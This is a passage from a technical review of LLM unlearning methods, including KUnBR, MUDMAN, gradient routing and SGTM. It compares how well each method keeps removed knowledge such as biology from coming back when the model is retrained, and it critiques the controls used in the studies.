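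| KUnBR | 29.2 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 52.3 |

Retraining recovered almost everything after RMU, which confirms Deeb and Roger's finding. It recovered much less after KUnBR. Accuracy after retraining was 59 percent of the starting value, and guessing alone would give 38 percent. KUnBR's collateral damage is similar to that of gradient difference and RMU, although the paper gives no general scores for the original model. For the historical dates, KUnBR's four general scores are identical to RMU's, which may be another copying error.

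Most of the improvement came from reinsertion. Without it, KUnBR reduces to gradient difference, and accuracy after retraining rises from 38.8 to 62.4 percent. Guo, Wen and colleagues also found that their choice of blocks lowered accuracy on the forget set more than choosing blocks near the output, blocks near the input or an even selection of all blocks. But this comparison does not include retraining, which KUnBR was designed to withstand. Choosing the same number of blocks at random, then retraining in the same way, would show whether the gradient score helps KUnBR withstand it.

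The number of blocks selected also had an erratic effect. When KUnBR selected the top quarter of 32 blocks, accuracy on the dates after retraining was 23.4 percent. It was 50.0 percent with the top half and 29.1 percent with the top three quarters. If high density marked the blocks that held the dates, selecting more blocks should not double this accuracy and then nearly halve it.

KUnBR's results also complicate Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining recovered little fine-tuned knowledge after unlearning with gradient difference or random incorrect answers. When Guo, Wen and colleagues tested both methods on birthdays in Llama 3 8B, accuracy after retraining was 80.2 percent with gradient difference and 73.8 percent with random incorrect answers. But accuracy was above 60 percent even before retraining, so the methods may have been run too weakly.

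### Blocking updates that harm other knowledge

MUDMAN, which Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, uses gradients in another way. Let gᵤ be the gradient of the unlearning loss for one weight and gᵣ the gradient of the retain loss. The update uses

g = gᵤ if gᵤ and gᵣ have the same sign, otherwise 0

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so when the unlearning gradient gᵤ and the retain gradient gᵣ have the same sign, the unlearning step also lowers the retain loss. To first order, a step of size η changes the retain loss by −η times the sum of gᵤgᵣ over the permitted weights. Every term in that sum is positive, so the retain loss can't rise if the step is small and the retain gradient is accurate. Sondej and colleagues estimate the retain gradient more accurately with a running average over recent batches.

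MUDMAN recomputes the permitted weights at every step, whereas SalUn fixes its mask once. MUDMAN's choice of weights also doesn't depend on the size of either gradient, so a weight with an unlearning gradient of 0.4 and a retain gradient of −0.001 stays frozen, although moving it would do almost no harm.

MUDMAN takes the unlearning gradient from a copy of the model that keeps training on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning makes the unwanted circuits dormant, so that gradients no longer identify them. Training the copy reactivates them. If this explanation is right, a saliency score computed on a partly unlearned model could miss weights that still hold the knowledge.

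The experiments used three models with 14 million to about 1 billion weights and covered Python coding and molecular biology. Every result was measured after a fixed amount of relearning, and an automated search tuned each method over hundreds of trials. Removing the sign rule hurt MUDMAN's results more than removing any other part, and the rule accounted for most of the reported 40 percent improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a copy of the model. TAR was run in an adapted form without its usual first step. The ablation supports blocking conflicting updates, but there was no control that blocked updates to a random half of the weights at each step.

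Without unlearning, the model scored 43.5 percent on WMDP's biology questions. A commenter on the progress report found MUDMAN's reduction in accuracy surprisingly weak, and a developer agreed that it was underwhelming. He blamed insufficient selectivity and the small overlap between the biology texts and the questions. He said a newer version with a better-targeted forget set lowered accuracy from 40 to 28 percent with little damage to performance on general text, but he did not show the relearning results.

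The search rejected any run that lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 1 percentage point. But Sondej and colleagues left out MMLU's questions on biology and health, the harmless science closest to the target, so a run could have passed even if the model had forgotten a great deal of ordinary biology.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* concludes that no other method it tried matched backpropagation for identifying which weights to attack. The alternatives included deleting neurons that were active on the forget task but not on other text, and deleting weights with large activations on both sides. Deleting weights worked much better than deleting neurons. Most of these comparisons used the smallest model and its coding task, and they test whether gradients show which weights to update, not whether they show where knowledge is stored.

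From other results in the same experiments, Sondej and colleagues infer that unlearning requires knowing accurately which weights other knowledge depends on, but only roughly which weights the unwanted knowledge depends on. They tried updating only the weights where changes seemed to damage the forget task most and everything else least. Updating about half of all weights worked best, which is roughly the share the sign rule already allows. Averaging the forget gradient over many batches, which should identify the relevant weights more reliably, did not help.

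Updating the output weights of the feed-forward layers, which contain the value vectors, harmed general performance so much that Sondej and colleagues advise against it. The best targets were the incoming weights that control whether a neuron becomes active. The researchers suggest that switching a neuron off also stops gradients from reaching its weights, which makes relearning difficult. In that case, the value vectors could still contain the knowledge, and unlearning would last because it had blocked access to them.

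Gradients from the original model also become outdated. When the developers computed the forget gradient once and reused it, the method initially worked about as well as the full version but later performed worse. Chen and colleagues saw circuits shift similarly while they trained larger models.

### Creating a location during training

Training can also put knowledge in a chosen place, so that nobody has to find it afterward. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies gradients by masks that depend on the training example, which controls where the model learns from each kind of data. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Wybitul and colleagues later used to separate biology from other subjects. SGTM reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats training text in one of three ways:

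| Text | What runs | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | the whole model | only the reserved part |
| Labeled as other material | the model with the reserved part set to zero | everything else |
| Unlabeled | the whole model | the whole model |

After training, the developers permanently set the reserved part to zero. The training described in the second row prepares the rest of the model to work without that part, which should prevent the dependence on reserved neurons that *Memorization Sinks* found.

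No classifier finds every hazardous document, so some hazardous text stays unlabeled. Once labeled examples have trained the reserved part of the model on the unwanted subject, unlabeled text on that subject also activates that part, and most of the resulting updates go there. The developers of gradient routing call this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model with 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted material. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they zeroed the reserved part, the remaining model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. This leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights.

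Gradient sizes partly showed where training had put the model's knowledge of Spanish. Relative to their own size, the reserved weights had much larger gradients on Spanish than on English. But the other weights had gradients of similar size on both languages, even though they had learned little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues conclude that gradient size alone may not capture what a model learns from an update, and that the update's direction probably matters too.

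Their main experiment trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia and removed biology. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. They then trained the finished model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it:

| How biology was removed | Relearning steps |
|---|---|
| RMU applied to a trained model | 50 |
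| Leaving biology articles out of training | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

Relearning took seven times as many steps with SGTM as with RMU, and about as many as with models that had never seen the biology articles. SGTM needed 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. Some of its resistance to relearning may come from producing a slightly worse model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a less fully trained one that had seen no biology articles, the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages.

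SGTM created the location where the knowledge is stored, so this success does not show that ordinary models keep hazardous knowledge in a few weights. The comparison with RMU also cannot settle whether location matters for a finished model, because the two methods differ in how the model learned biology. A closer test would train an ordinary model, use gradients to choose as many neurons and heads as SGTM reserves, and set those to zero.

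The models were also too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues instead measured the models' ability to predict biology articles. Wybitul and colleagues used models of the same size in 2026. *LACUNA* used similar gradient masks in models with up to 7 billion weights, and its relearning results were promising for some kinds of data. However, it confined personal records rather than a hazardous capability.
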